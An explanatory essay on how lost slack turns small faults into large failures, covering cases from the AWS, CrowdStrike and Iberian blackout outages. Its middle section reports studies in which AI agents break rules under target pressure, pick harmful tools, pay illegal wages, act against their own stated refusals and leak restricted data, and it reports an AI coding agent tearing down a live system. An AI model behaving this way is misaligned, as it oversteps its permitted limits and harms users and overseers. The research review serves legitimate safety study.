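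The size of the effect is hard to judge. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that the report expresses effects in standard deviations, which describe how respondents compare with one another. These can't be converted into extra failures per hundred releases. The Agile Admin, a blog by software practitioners, suggests that companies accept the instability because shipping more features earns more than the occasional outage costs. If so, this is an example of the cost gradient Rasmussen described.

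Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports far worse figures from the company's own 2026 data, in which AI use was associated with 243% more incidents per pull request and 16% more merged pull requests per developer. Together, these would mean about four times as many incidents per developer. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells measurement tools to engineering managers, so its figures deserve less weight than an independent study's. But they don't directly contradict He and colleagues, who counted reverts rather than incidents.

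### How an overload can outlast its cause

Metastable failures continue after engineers have fixed whatever started them. Systems that run efficiently at high load are the most vulnerable. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Each user's app waits one second for an answer and then tries again, up to three times in all.

1. A brief fault stops the server for five seconds. By the time it restarts, 9,600 requests are waiting, including repeats.
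2. The server works through them in order. Each new request now waits almost ten seconds, so by the time the server answers it, the app has given up.
3. Because nobody gets an answer in time, every app tries three times. The server receives 2,400 requests a second, more than twice what it can handle.
4. The queue grows by 1,400 requests a second, although the original fault has gone.

The server is now running at full speed without helping any users. It will stay that way until engineers either turn away more than half the users or empty the queue and hold back new requests while it catches up.

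If the server had normally received 300 requests a second, it would have recovered from the same fault by itself. Even with three tries per request, users would have sent only 900 requests a second, and the server would have caught up in about half a minute. When normal traffic is above 333 requests a second, a third of the server's capacity, the server works normally day to day but can't recover from such a fault without help.

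An optimiser could raise the load from 300 to 800 without any harm appearing in months of data. Google's schedulers raise the normal load in this way by packing more jobs onto each machine. Whether the higher load makes a system metastable depends on how much extra work a failure creates.

Losing a cache can have the same effect as retries. A cache stores recent answers so that most requests never reach the main database. If it handles 90% of requests, losing it sends the database ten times its normal load. If engineers improve the cache to handle 95%, the database has half as much to do, and a manager might halve the database's size to save money. Losing the cache would then send the smaller database 20 times its normal load. The overloaded database may also be too slow to refill the cache, which keeps the load high.

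### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at its data centres in northern Virginia that began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. A fault in automated software triggered the outage, and an overload made recovery much slower.

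DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS automatically updates DynamoDB's addresses there. One program writes plans listing the addresses, and three independent copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them. AWS runs three so that the system can keep working if one fails.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The second Enactor then cleared out old plans, including the one that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's main address empty, and the automation couldn't repair it. The redundancy that protected AWS against losing an Enactor also made this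 failure possible, because it required two Enactors running at once.

Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Other failures continued for almost 12 more hours:

| Pacific time | Main problem | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Programs can't reach DynamoDB | Empty address record |
| 2:25 to 5:28 am | New virtual machines won't start | Overloaded management system |
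| 5:28 to 10:36 am | New virtual machines lack network connections | Backlog of delayed updates |
| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Some connections to customers' services fail | Safety checks remove working equipment |

The second row closely resembles a metastable failure. A management system has to check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and AWS can't start new virtual machines on a server without one. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the first failure. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to renew at once that its attempts timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the system's machines, which emptied the queues. Just over an hour later, every server had a lease again.

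AWS doesn't report how busy this system was on a normal day, so the outage isn't evidence that the company had cut spare capacity too far. Even a system with plenty of spare capacity might fail if all its leases expired together. Spare capacity did matter in the last row of the table, though. Safety checks wrongly flagged some working equipment as faulty, and the automation took it out of service. Customers' applications had more connection errors if the remaining equipment couldn't carry their load.

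Faster diagnosis would have made little direct difference, since finding the original fault took less than 6% of the total time. The account doesn't show whether staff cuts lengthened the recovery, because it omits the number and experience of the engineers who worked on it. The 109 minutes between 2:25 and 4:14 am would be the most useful period to examine, because experience with the system would have been most valuable then. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse, and engineers tried several remedies before one worked. A fair test would compare recovery times for similar failures before and after job cuts, in teams that lost people and teams that didn't.

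AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much equipment the safety checks can remove, to test recovery from lost leases, and to slow incoming work when a queue grows long. Most of these changes address how the failure spread and how long it lasted, so they would also help if something else triggered a similar failure.

### The dispute over AI-assisted changes at Amazon

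According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages. One was in December 2025, when, according to Last Week in AWS, an AI coding assistant called Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system, disabling a tool that customers in mainland China use to track their spending.

A senior Amazon employee quoted by The Stack said engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the AWS outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and called the claim of a second outage "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. The engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

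These explanations are compatible, because the permissions determined what damage was possible and the agent took the step that caused it. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but when an agent works alone, there is no pause in which a colleague might object.

Amazon's shopping website later had larger failures, with several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for about six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many customers or systems. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were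 "not yet fully established".

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It said an engineering team had made an error, and Amazon's systems had let that error do more damage than they should have. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes the meeting as mandatory, while Amazon says it routinely reviews outages at a weekly meeting.

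Even a full list of incidents wouldn't show whether AI made failures more likely unless we also knew what share of all changes AI had assisted. If AI helps with 80% of changes and has no effect on quality, about 80% of failures will still involve AI. If it helps with 10% of changes but is involved in 30% of failures, those changes fail almost four times as often as the others. Amazon hasn't given the figures needed for this comparison. Its own explanation, that one error spread too far, is about coupling, which makes mistakes more damaging whether a person or AI makes them.

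Requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes gives more work to the people who already have the least time. If each approval takes 15 minutes, 20 a day would take an engineer five hours. Under that load, reviewers might start to approve changes silently, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. Amazon has also changed what it rewards. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that new guidelines for engineers emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. But the article also describes an AWS team that took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week, so the pressure for speed remains.

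### The outages of November 2026 and the patching load

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA outage stopped flights from taking off nationwide for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer, and said AI hadn't caused the outage.

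Seven outages in a week could be chance, because unrelated events sometimes cluster. If newsworthy outages averaged two a week and happened independently, a week with seven or more would come about once every four years. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one. In a quieter week, a sign-in problem on Marriott's website might not have made the national news.

The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to AI, though an indirect one. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used in much of the web, and organisations rushed to install patches to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance".

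Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, describes what organisations lose when they rush to install patches. When he was chief information officer of Chicago, his team let patches "bake in" by waiting for other organisations to find out whether they broke anything. This delay gave the team slack in time, but Goldstein, now a cybersecurity professor, thinks organisations can no longer safely wait, because attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days.

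Security teams gave up this slack to avoid a different danger, not because of Rasmussen's cost gradient, and so moved closer to causing an outage themselves. But cost pressure had already made many of them more fragile. Goldstein cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 62% of US technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced compromises in areas such as security.

The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026. If one fix in 500 breaks something at a particular company, installing 100 fixes a month would cause a failure about every five months, while installing 1,100 would cause about two a month. The real figure would depend on how many fixes the company needs and how many arrive together in one update. Waiting a week would let the company avoid some faulty patches, but would also give attackers a week to exploit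 the flaws that the working patches fix.

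## AI agents that break safety rules under pressure

Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients act on people who want to save money or make their work easier. An AI agent doesn't get tired or worry about a budget, but the company that runs it may give it targets, deadlines and a limited number of steps. If these pressures push agents to break rules, replacing staff with agents won't remove the gradients.

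Researchers use "drift" both for agents breaking rules under pressure and for the slow change in organisations that Dekker described. An organisation drifts over years, as each relaxed practice becomes the standard for the next, whereas an agent can abandon a rule within minutes, during a single task. The agent then starts the next task with the original rule, unless it keeps a memory between tasks or its developer retrains it. Repeated lapses become organisational drift only if something carries them forward, such as a manager who sees that they did no harm and loosens the agent's instructions.

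### A model of pressure within one task

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, proposed a model of why an agent breaks a rule partway through a task. Leaving out a term for how sensitive each AI model is, they define

pressure = (work still needed / steps or time remaining) × urgency

The agent then chooses the action with the lowest value of

pressure × (chance of failing the task) + penalty × (1 if the action breaks a rule, otherwise 0)

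If the agent is certain to fail by obeying the rule and certain to succeed by breaking it, it breaks the rule as soon as the pressure exceeds the penalty. For example, if the task needs 20 more steps, urgency is 1 and the penalty is 2, the agent obeys the rule when it has 40 steps left but breaks it when it has fewer than 10.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that violations are inevitable, even in a task without obstacles, because pressure grows without limit as the steps run out. They think a larger penalty would not help. But their conclusion assumes that the penalty is fixed. If the penalty grew along with the pressure, or if other software blocked forbidden actions, the agent would obey the rules no matter how few steps remained.

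Pressure doesn't have to grow as an agent uses up its available steps, because each successful step also reduces the work left. If an agent has 50 steps of work and 100 steps available, its ratio of remaining work to available steps starts at 0.5. After 40 successful steps, it has 10 steps of work and 60 steps available, and the ratio has fallen to 0.17. The ratio rises only if more than half of the steps fail. With 55 steps available instead of 100, it rises if more than one step in 11 fails. The spare steps are slack, so the model implies that an agent with more slack is less likely to break rules. Jiang and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual, so these figures only illustrate how the model works.

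The main experiment compared requests with low and high urgency, using 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, software tools and medicine. It didn't test the effect of a shrinking budget. A rule prohibited the only feasible or efficient way to reach the goal. Where no permitted plan existed, the agent was supposed to refuse and explain why, and a justified refusal counted as a success.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
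|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure, but only two succeeded more often. Jiang and colleagues also argue that models with better reasoning are more prone to violations because they can make better excuses. Yet GPT-4o and Gemini followed more rules under high pressure than the other three did under low pressure. Many of the rules concerned budgets or forbidden tools rather than danger, and the paper reports no margins of error.

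Hiding the urgent wording from the part of the agent that makes plans reduced Gemini's drop from 22 percentage points to 12.5, which suggests that the wording caused some of the violations. The same change barely helped GPT-4o, and asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plans first didn't help at all.

An earlier paper, Jiang and Tang's *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), came closer to testing limited resources. They lengthened travel-planning tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, and separately made the agents' tools unreliable. Both changes led agents to follow fewer rules. But an agent in a long task may also lose track of its original instructions, so pressure isn't the only possible explanation.

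### Targets that agents can't meet within the rules

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, used a better control. Eight models each worked through 30 rounds of a simulated job and remembered the earlier rounds. In one version, the target became harder after every ten rounds. In the control version it stayed the same, and no model broke the rules in either of these two jobs:

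| Rounds with rising targets | Violations when managing investments | Violations when setting wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 to 20 | 87.5% | 0% |
| 21 to 30 | 84.0% | 43.8% |

The investment violations began once no permitted trade could reach the target. In the wage job, the first increase in pressure caused no violations, but five of the eight models paid illegal wages when the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. In a third job, on an online platform, rising targets had almost no effect.

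This is good evidence that targets can cause violations, but it doesn't look like gradual drift. When managing investments, seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the limit at least 90% of the time after a single change in the target. A manager watching for a slow rise in violations would have had no warning. The experiment raised targets in jumps, so it can't show how agents would respond to a gradual rise. It does suggest that the gap between a target and the best result the rules allow is a useful kind of slack.

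Ling and colleagues also found that testing whether agents refuse bad requests can miss this problem. In separate one-off tests, none of the eight models exceeded an investment limit when a user explicitly asked them to, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a target for returns.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents two simulated tools for the same task and warned them not to use one because it would cause harm. The safe tool always returned an error. Pressure, such as a deadline or scarce resources, made agents more likely to choose the harmful tool, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for doing so reached 79%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool's name made the danger obvious but 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, even though the warning was the same.

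Other results suggest that violations aren't inevitable. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In results updated in 2026, nine of 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs, and Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 broke none in its 80 runs, but because those runs covered only 40 different tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. The benchmark has no version without a performance target, so it can't show how many of the other models' violations were due to pressure.

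How often agents broke the rules also depended on the setting. Agents preparing data for a journal submission broke them in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents doing nearly the same work for a grant application.

### Refusing in words and then acting

Agents often seem to know that they are breaking a rule. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical.

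Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, found a similar gap between words and actions. They asked seven older models to delete a patient's record for fun. Six refused in words, but four of the six then used their tools anyway. One agent called the request unethical and illegal, but repeatedly opened the file and then tried to run code to delete the record.

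This is weak evidence about pressure, because the request was malicious and involved no target or deadline. Each model attempted this task only once, and the researchers counted any use of a tool as unsafe, even opening the file. But the study does identify a design fault. The refusal was only text, so the software running the agent kept prompting it for another action. Yu and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks each action against what the agent has already refused to do and can end the task.

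### Responsibility in teams of agents

Dividing work among agents can also lead them to break shared limits. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department where five agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit. A shared cap limited the total paid to each customer, but the agents exceeded it in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger pressure to meet targets, they made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often.

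The ferry at Zeebrugge had lost its stability margin in much the same way, but the agents' problem was easier to fix. After the researchers changed the workflow, payments stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, although these runs used only one set of models. In another of their simulations, removing time pressure did more than any other change they tested to get contracts to the right reviewer.

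Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for at most 14, at $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge.

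With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's software did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap in one task is a poor predictor of its gap in another.

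Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it endangered patients or try to fix it. Across five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When runs were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was only about 4 points. This link is a statistical association. In the news task, the same behaviour clearly explained part of the gap for only one model.

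The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers focused on safety. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

The two goals conflicted, so the teams had to miss at least one and weren't simply breaking a safety rule. They gave more weight to cost than single agents did. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal. Their tests were limited to Claude models.

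### From simulations to deployed agents

These experiments mostly measure what agents do when a goal and a rule conflict, because researchers build the conflict into the tasks. The number of violations in a real business also depends on how often such conflicts arise. Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 tasks a month and break the rule in 30% of conflicts. If one task in 1,000 involves a conflict, they commit 30 violations a month. If tighter targets raise that to one task in ten, the same agents commit 3,000.

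Li and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate how often deployed agents break rules. Newer models may also behave differently. The team compared nine models with their predecessors and found that five broke rules less often and four more often.

A deployed agent that can ask a person for help won't necessarily do so. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents could check what information a requester was allowed to see, but none asked in any of the 90 runs. The requester received restricted information in 70 of them.

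There is fairly strong evidence that a target can affect agents the way Rasmussen's cost gradient affects people. There is less evidence for an equivalent of his effort gradient, because the studies of long tasks and unreliable tools can't separate the effects of pressure from ordinary mistakes. None of these experiments shows an organisation's rules loosening over years.

### An extra check that doesn't tire

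Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can also make a laboratory safer by checking for hazards alongside people, because it doesn't get tired or gradually accept a dangerous routine. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both. If the person is exhausted and misses half, that rises to 15%. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

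The 6% figure is illustrative, and it would be higher if the person and the AI shared blind spots. Radpour acknowledges that people may also become less careful when they know an AI is checking. If the two miss hazards independently, the person's detection rate would have to fall from 80% to about 33% to cancel the benefit of adding the AI. But if the laboratory dropped the human check to save money, it would miss 30% of hazards, up from 20% before it had the AI.

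An AI that doesn't tire can still skip checks, as the customer service agents did under pressure. A checker is more likely to be reliable if it has no sales target or deadline, and if ordinary software runs it every time instead of letting the agent doing the work decide whether to run it.

Even a reliable checker takes up people's time. Radpour regards false alarms as a minor inconvenience compared with missed hazards. Suppose 10 of 1,000 experiments are hazardous, and the AI catches 7 of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Staff then have to investigate about 57 warnings to find 7 hazards. If they have no spare time, they may start to dismiss warnings without looking.

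## Large failures that more slack would not have prevented

Two recent failures look like counterexamples to the idea that lost slack is what turns small disturbances into large failures, since both occurred despite spare capacity. In July 2024 a faulty software update disabled millions of computers, including spares. In April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power while Spain was generating more electricity than it needed.

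Slack can prevent a failure from starting, limit how far it spreads or speed up recovery, but a given resource may do only one of these. For example, a spare technician can't stop a bad update from arriving, but can get computers working again sooner.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file describing new signs to look for, and the file crashed Windows computers around the world. BCI's *Crisis plans against third-parties* (2024) gives the reported number of crashed computers as 8.5 million.

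CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a software release in February. Files of this type could list 21 values to check, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software never tried to read it. The July file required a specific 21st value, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one.

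CrowdStrike's engineers ran automated tests and a stress test, and a separate program checked each file before release. But the tests all accepted anything as the 21st value, and the checking program was built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply that value. More tests of the same kind would have missed the fault, but one that required a specific 21st value would have found it.

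Spare computers didn't help if they ran the same software and received the same file. Slack in time would have limited the damage, because CrowdStrike could have released the file in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike now uses staged releases and gives customers more control over when they install these files. As with security patches, delaying these files leaves computers exposed to new attacks for longer.

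Ten days later, about 99% of the computers were back online. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again at every restart and technicians had to repair them one by one. Suppose a company has 10,000 such computers and each repair takes 15 minutes. Twenty technicians would each need 125 hours to repair them all, but could repair the 500 most important in just over six.

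Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, found that the effects varied between firms. Firms that had mapped their important services, and what they depended on, could restore those services first, according to Computing's *UK financial firms urged to bolster resilience against future tech outages*. This is plausible, but the FCA was promoting its own rules on such planning and didn't publish a comparison of recovery times.

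### Backups that fail together

Suppose that each of two backups fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 1,000. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of it, so a third backup of the same kind would barely help. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would help much more, reducing the chance to about 1 in 1,700.

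A company that ran a different security product on half its computers would have kept that half working in July 2024. It would also have had two products to buy, update and learn, which makes this kind of protection an obvious target for cost-cutting. Dropping one product wouldn't change the number of spare machines, so counting them wouldn't reveal the lost protection.

### What Spain's grid was short of

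The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel found no single cause, but its work can be used to identify which kind of slack was missing. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's findings on generation, inertia and voltage. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in the grid's frequency.

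| Kind of slack | Before the blackout | Would more have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts | Probably not |
| Line capacity | Lines were lightly loaded | No, it tended to raise the voltage |
| Inertia | Above the recommended level | No, according to the panel's simulations |
| Voltage control | Weak and often slow | Yes, according to the panel's simulations |

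Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a power line does both, producing a fairly constant amount but absorbing an amount that rises with the square of the current.

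Suppose a line produces 100 units of reactive power and absorbs 100. At half the current it absorbs only 25, and the surplus of 75 pushes up the voltage. If the current halves because a second, identical line takes half the load, the two lines together produce 200 units and absorb 50, leaving a surplus of 150.

Spare line capacity protects a grid against overloads, which are the danger in the models of critical loading, but it added to the problem in Spain. In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, but both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

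Shortly after 12:32 pm, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules made these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada shut down because of high voltage, disconnecting another 355 megawatts. With even less reactive power being absorbed, the voltage rose at other plants and they disconnected too. Within half a minute, Spain and Portugal lost their links to the rest of Europe.

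An automatic safeguard made things worse by raising the voltage further. When the loss of generation lowered the grid's frequency, the safeguard cut off customers, as its designers intended. This lightened the load on the lines again and removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power.

### Reserves that were too slow

Spain had unused equipment for lowering the voltage. Only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected at 12:32 (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026). Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

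Albustami and Taha also simulated this kind of cascade on several test networks. In one case, the power plants had 1,434 units of unused capacity to absorb reactive power, and using just 73 of them prevented all four further disconnections. The network also had 400 units of manually switched reactors, but these didn't help because they took 30 seconds to connect and the plants disconnected within one second.

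Spain may also have let its fast reserve shrink. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. One plant had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which suggests that they were also short of time.

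The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), instead blamed certain power plants for failing to provide the fast voltage control the rules required. The expert panel's findings partly support both accounts. Some conventional plants did fall short of the requirements and faced no financial penalty for it.

The margin for error was also small. Spain allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. In Rasmussen's terms, the marginal boundary was at most 5 kilovolts from the real one. The usual European limit of 420 would have left a margin of 15 to 20. But a stricter limit might not have prevented the first large disconnection, because the main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts. The equipment that disconnects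 plants often measures voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it may already be too high.

After a failure, anyone can name a kind of slack that was missing, and accounts of drift have the same hindsight problem. The panel's simulations partly address this objection, because they could have shown that extra voltage control made no difference, as they did for extra inertia.

### Restarting the grid

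Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Some power plants can start without outside electricity, so they serve as a backup for restarting the grid. In several Spanish regions, attempts to rebuild the grid from these plants failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. More of these plants would have helped only if they worked. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

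After the blackout, Red Eléctrica scheduled more gas plants to keep the voltage stable. *Los españoles han pagado 2.000 millones de euros desde el apagón* (Leal, 2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that this cost an extra €1.94 billion, or almost €4 million a day. Existing wind and solar plants can provide some of the same voltage control. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had qualified to adjust their reactive power on instruction. Much of the missing slack was therefore already built, but the rules hadn't required plants to provide it.

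### How redundancy can reduce safety

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Extra guards can introduce a common cause of failure, because any of them might be working for the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 100 has almost a 10% chance. One insider who knows the alarms and schedules may be able to defeat all the other guards.

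People also work less carefully when they expect others to catch what they miss, which Sagan called shirking. Suppose a guard working alone notices 90% of intruders. Two equally careful guards who miss intruders independently would let 1% past. If each relaxes and notices 70%, they let 9% past, barely better than the 10% that one careful guard lets past. If each notices less than about 68%, the two together do worse than one careful guard. The teams of AI agents that left safety problems to one another had a similar weakness.

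Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take more risks. If a backup halves the chance of a dangerous event becoming an accident, but managers then allow twice as many dangerous events, the expected number of accidents stays the same. Unlike shirking, overcompensation can undermine any kind of slack, including spare time or distance.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a simple simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. Like the simulations of drift, this one can't show how real organisations behave. Sagan's argument is a good reason to examine each added backup, but it doesn't establish that the typical backup does harm.

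### Does stock hide defects?

Lean production, a way of running factories that Toyota made famous, treats large stocks as a problem in themselves. Suppose a machine makes 100 parts an hour, and 1,000 parts are waiting between it and the next step. If the machine starts making faulty parts, the next worker finds the first one 10 hours later, after the machine has made 1,000 of them. With 50 parts waiting, the worker finds the fault in half an hour, after 50 bad parts. A small stock also runs out soon after the machine stops, which stops the next step too and gives everyone a reason to fix the machine properly.

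If this happens once a month, the smaller stock prevents 11,400 faulty parts a year. A 10-hour breakdown now loses the factory 950 parts of production, which the larger stock would have covered completely, but such breakdowns would have to happen once a month to cancel the gain. The argument for lean stock is therefore strong when faults are frequent. Google's Autopilot similarly reduced both spare memory and failures by responding faster.

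The argument doesn't apply to rare shocks. By running with little stock, a factory can learn from a fault that recurs every month, but it won't learn how to survive a supplier fire that happens once in 30 years. A stock of 1,000 parts wouldn't help much either, because it would run out after 10 hours of a closure that lasts several weeks. A reserve for that kind of shock has to be much larger, and someone has to inspect parts as they are made so that the reserve doesn't hide defects.

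MHL News' *When good supply chains go bad* reports that Vinod Singhal, who studies supply chains, thinks companies' emphasis on cutting costs removed too much slack and made disruptions more common. The article bases this on his study of more than 800 disruptions, but a collection of disruptions can't show how many firms cut their inventory and had no trouble.

### Comparing firms with more and less slack

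*The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness* (Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang, 2009) compared publicly traded firms that had all suffered supply chain disruptions, using 307 disruptions announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less at firms with more slack in their supply chains. Having several lines of business made no significant difference.

The study measures what investors expected the disruption to cost, not how long production stopped or whether anyone was hurt. Because every firm in the sample had a disruption, the study also can't show whether slack prevents disruptions. It is relevant to slack's other two roles, limiting the spread of a disruption and speeding recovery.

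The sample includes only disruptions that firms announced, which could hide part of the benefit of slack. A firm with a week's stock might never announce a three-day stoppage, because its customers wouldn't notice. The disruptions it does announce would then be worse than average, so its share price would fall further. But well-run firms may both keep more slack and handle trouble better, which would make slack look more useful than it is.

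Financial trouble could also cause both low slack and a bad outcome. In Singhal's research, firms' operating income had already fallen sharply in the year before the disruption. A struggling firm might cut its inventory and neglect its suppliers at the same time.

Hendricks and Singhal (2009), in *Demand-Supply Mismatches and Stock Market Reaction*, studied 276 announcements of excess inventory between 1990 and 2002 and found that share prices fell. Such announcements often mean that a firm has failed to sell its goods, so the finding is weak evidence against keeping a deliberate reserve. But it helps explain why managers who answer to shareholders might prefer to hold too little inventory.

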